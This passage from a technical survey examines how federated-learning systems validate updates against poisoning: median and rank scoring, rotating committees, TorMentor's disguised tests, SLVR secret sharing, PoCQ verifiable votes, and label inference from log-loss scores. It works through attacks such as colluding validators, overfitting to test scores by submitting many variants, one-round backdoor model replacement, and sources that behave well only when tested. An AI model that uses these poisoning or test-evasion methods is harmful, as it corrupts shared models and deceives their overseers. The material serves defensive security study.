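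As long as fewer than half of the validators lie, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest scores. This protection is weaker when honest scores differ widely, and a problem that appears only in one clinic's patients may not show in the median.

Using ranks also limits the damage a lying validator can do. If five validators rank ten models and one liar moves the worst model from tenth to first, that model's average rank improves only from 10 to 8.2. But ranks, like Gauntlet's ratings, don't show how bad the worst model is.

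In the method from Zhao and colleagues, yes-or-no reports for each class also limit how much a validator can exaggerate. A poisoned sub-model is very unlikely to be assigned only malicious validators, so false reports would rarely save it. Condemning an honest sub-model is much easier, because one unfavourable report halves its contribution and a second removes it. Suppose ten honest nodes contributed to the sub-model, and the server picks three validators at random from the other 90 nodes, ten of which are malicious. At least one of the three validators will be malicious about 30 per cent of the time, and at least two about 3 per cent of the time. False reports could therefore weaken many honest contributions.

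#### Committees that change each round

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, scored each update by the median of the accuracies that a committee of nodes measured. The best-scoring nodes of each round form the next committee, and members don't train while they serve. In the test, malicious members colluded by giving malicious updates scores of 90 to 100 per cent. The method withstood a much higher share of malicious nodes than plain averaging or the median of the updates did. However, the malicious updates contained random noise, which honest validators can usually recognise.

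Li and colleagues argued that an honest majority on the first committee would keep malicious nodes off all later ones. They also considered nodes that behave well until they have enough seats. They calculated that, in a network with 1,000 participating nodes, such nodes have a noticeable chance of gaining a committee majority only if they make up more than half of the network. Small networks are more vulnerable. If three of ten hospitals are malicious and the server draws a committee of three at random, the malicious hospitals have a majority 18 per cent of the time.

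Choosing the committee by score can also keep hospitals with unusual patients from ever serving. Li and colleagues acknowledged that this may make the mix of data more uneven.

*Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (2025) has committee members score one another's models by validation loss, and only the few models with the best median scores enter the shared model. A member can therefore improve its own chances by giving its rivals bad scores, although the median limits what one member can achieve alone. Members cannot serve on the committee twice in a row.

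### Making the test hard to prepare for

An attacker who can see its scores can exploit them without seeing the validation data. Suppose B makes 100 variants of a harmful model, each 1 point less accurate than the current shared model, and has them all tested on the same 1,000 X-rays. Suppose the standard error of the difference is 0.63 points, as in the earlier example with 1,000 X-rays. The luckiest of 100 independent results is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so B's best variant would appear about 0.6 points better than the current model.

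On new X-rays, the same variant would again be about 1 point worse on average. Changing validators therefore helps, but a hospital that serves as a validator again may bring the same X-rays. Limiting the number of submissions or hiding their scores also makes this kind of search harder.

#### Tests that look like training

A source might behave well only when it knows someone is testing it. *Dancing in the Dark* (Fung, Grant and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with TorMentor, a system that makes test requests look like ordinary training requests. A curator defines the task and supplies the validation set, and a separate server, the broker, coordinates the training. All communication passes through Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom.

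At random times, the broker saves a copy of the shared model and sends it to every source instead of the current version. Each source returns an update as usual. The broker measures how much each update changes the validation error of the saved copy and adds up the results over several tests. If a source's total is too harmful, it has to solve harder computing puzzles before it can contribute again, which slows it down. (The published pseudocode appears to have the sign wrong and would penalise helpful updates.)

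One test used eight sources and a threshold of 2 per cent. When half of the sources were poisoned, the broker penalised all the poisoned ones within 30 seconds, and the model recovered. When three-quarters were poisoned, the model lost much of its accuracy within 20 seconds and had difficulty recovering.

Disguising tests as ordinary training requests works best against sources that poison repeatedly. If one request in ten is a test, a source that poisons a single reply at random has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the tests. Model replacement, which can plant a backdoor in one round, could therefore often escape detection.

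Random noise added to updates for privacy can also interfere with the test. The broker flagged every honest source when the threshold was 0.5 per cent and the noise was strong. Training succeeded with weaker noise. Fung and colleagues left the choice of settings to future work.

Sources must trust that the broker follows the procedure and that the curator's validation set is sound. Fung and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious curator could supply junk data to make honest sources look harmful. In their measurements, using Tor made training about 4 to 7.5 times slower, although they ran the poisoning tests without it.

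### Calculating scores under encryption

In SLVR, validators don't report scores, so they can't misreport them. Each node splits its validation data into secret shares and sends them to several computing servers. In the simplest form of secret sharing, a pixel with the value 37 might become 62, 81 and 94. These numbers add up to 237, which becomes 37 if the arithmetic wraps around at 100. Any one or two of them reveal nothing about the pixel.

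The servers compute on the shares and exchange messages when they need to multiply hidden values. This lets them find each model's average gain in accuracy without revealing any individual score. Choi and colleagues assume that most of the servers are honest, so a hospital has to trust the servers not to collude to reconstruct its data.

A malicious node can still submit corrupted validation data. Choi and colleagues model the worst case as a gain of +1 or −1, the largest possible change in accuracy. With 21 validators, SLVR discards the five highest and five lowest gains, which removes up to five such extreme gains in the same direction.

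A sixth malicious validator could make a poisoned model appear harmless. Suppose the model has a true gain of −0.10 on the data of each of the 15 honest validators, and the six malicious validators produce gains of +1. Trimming the five highest and five lowest scores leaves one false score and ten honest ones, which average (1 − 10 × 0.10)/11 = 0. If 10 of 100 nodes are malicious and the 21 validators are a random sample of all nodes, the chance that more than five are malicious is about 0.5 per cent.

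Honest labelling errors are also a problem, because each node draws its validation data at random from its training data, so both can contain the same errors. Encryption ensures that the servers score the model on the data they received, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are right.

The 58-minute round mentioned earlier assumed three servers that all followed the protocol. Guarding against a server that deliberately miscalculates would normally take longer. The measurement is also coarse, because each node has only ten validation examples and one example changes its accuracy by 10 percentage points. If the time grew in proportion to the number of examples, a round with 100 per node would take almost ten hours.

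### Votes that others can check

Some systems record validators' votes on a blockchain, a shared record that participants cannot secretly alter, but this doesn't show that the votes were honest. In *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (2021), a validator votes against a model if its accuracy on the validator's test data falls more than a set threshold below that of a model the validator trained itself. Other nodes can't repeat the test because they don't have the data. The researchers also chose the threshold using records from their simulations, which real validators would not have.

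If every node had the same public validation set, anyone could check a score, but an attacker could then train a poisoned model to do well on exactly those examples.

*PoCQ* avoids validation data altogether, so its votes depend on the updates themselves:

1. Each source publishes a hash of its update, which is a short code that commits it to that update. It also publishes the size of the change in each of the model's four main groups of parameters.
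2. A public rule assigns each update to between four and six validators, and only they receive it.
3. Each validator compares the four sizes with the medians of the other updates it holds. If at least two are more than 2.5 times or less than a tenth of the median, it votes to reject. It also rejects updates that point clearly against the median direction.
4. The validator publishes its vote with the numbers behind it.

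If a validator calls an update's four sizes abnormal when all of them are close to the medians, anyone can use the published sizes to show that it lied. Only nodes that hold the updates can check an update's direction, so a rejected source can challenge the validator to disclose the updates it used. The system permanently removes a validator whose vote contradicts the evidence.

In tests with 20 nodes, three, six or nine validators voted against every update they received. The system removed all of them and no honest nodes, and the model's accuracy was between 75.8 and 76.8 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent without an attack. In a test with six lying validators and four sources that sent carefully designed poisoned updates, the system removed all six validators but none of the four sources. It also suspended four honest nodes, and accuracy fell to 67.7 per cent.

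These tests covered validators that falsely reject good updates, but not validators that falsely approve bad ones, which are harder to expose. An attacker can reverse the sign of every number in an update without changing any number's size. A validator working with the attacker could then publish a false direction and approve the update. Only a rejected source may challenge a vote, so nobody could challenge this approval, although other validators could outvote it.

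Checking a vote also doesn't show that the update is clean. Under one attack designed to stay within the normal range, *PoCQ* rejected none of the poisoned updates when nodes had different data. *PoCQ* needs an honest majority. When malicious nodes sent reversed updates, accuracy was 77.6 per cent with 8 malicious nodes out of 20 and 13.2 per cent with 10.

Validation took each validator 125 milliseconds per round, and the whole protocol lengthened each round by only about 8 per cent.

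*DICE* (2026) makes validators commit to hashes of their results before revealing them, which stops a validator from waiting to copy someone else's answer. The validators agree on a common fingerprint of the results before the full results come out. This suits validators who repeat the same calculation better than hospitals testing on different private X-rays. Commitments also can't stop validators from agreeing on a false answer in advance.

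### What scores reveal about private data

Validation results reveal information about the validator's data, and more detailed reports reveal more. The confusion matrices in performance weighting show how many validation patients a hospital has with each disease. In Zhao and colleagues' method, nodes send the server lists of classes, which could reveal that a hospital treats a stigmatised disease. A BaFFLe validator sends only one yes-or-no vote per round.

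A precise loss can reveal individual labels. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) describes ways to recover every label in a two-class test set from one score. The log loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For example, an attacker might submit pneumonia probabilities of 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6 for three hidden X-rays and receive a loss of 0.658.

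Multiplying the loss by −3 and taking the exponential gives 0.139, the product of the three probabilities for the correct answers. Multiplying that by the three denominators (3 × 4 × 6 = 72) gives 10, or 2 × 5. The first and third patients therefore have pneumonia, and the second doesn't. Any other set of diagnoses would have given a different product.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extends such attacks to any number of classes. Recovering all labels from a single score can require extremely precise arithmetic, but the paper also gives attacks that work with limited precision and with noise added to the scores. Rounding a loss or adding a little noise is therefore not a reliable defence.

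These attacks assume that the attacker can choose a separate prediction for each hidden example. A source that submits a model has less control, because the model must recognise a particular X-ray to treat it differently from the rest. But an attacker who already has one patient's X-ray could train a model to predict 0.99 for that image and 0.5 for all others. On 1,000 validation X-rays, the loss would be 0.693 if that image isn't among them, 0.692 if it is and the patient has pneumonia, and 0.697 if it is and the patient doesn't.

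This attack works only if the attacker can see the loss, so hiding individual scores, as SLVR does, prevents it. The finished shared model could still reveal something about the data, a risk that Choi and colleagues left outside the scope of their protocol.
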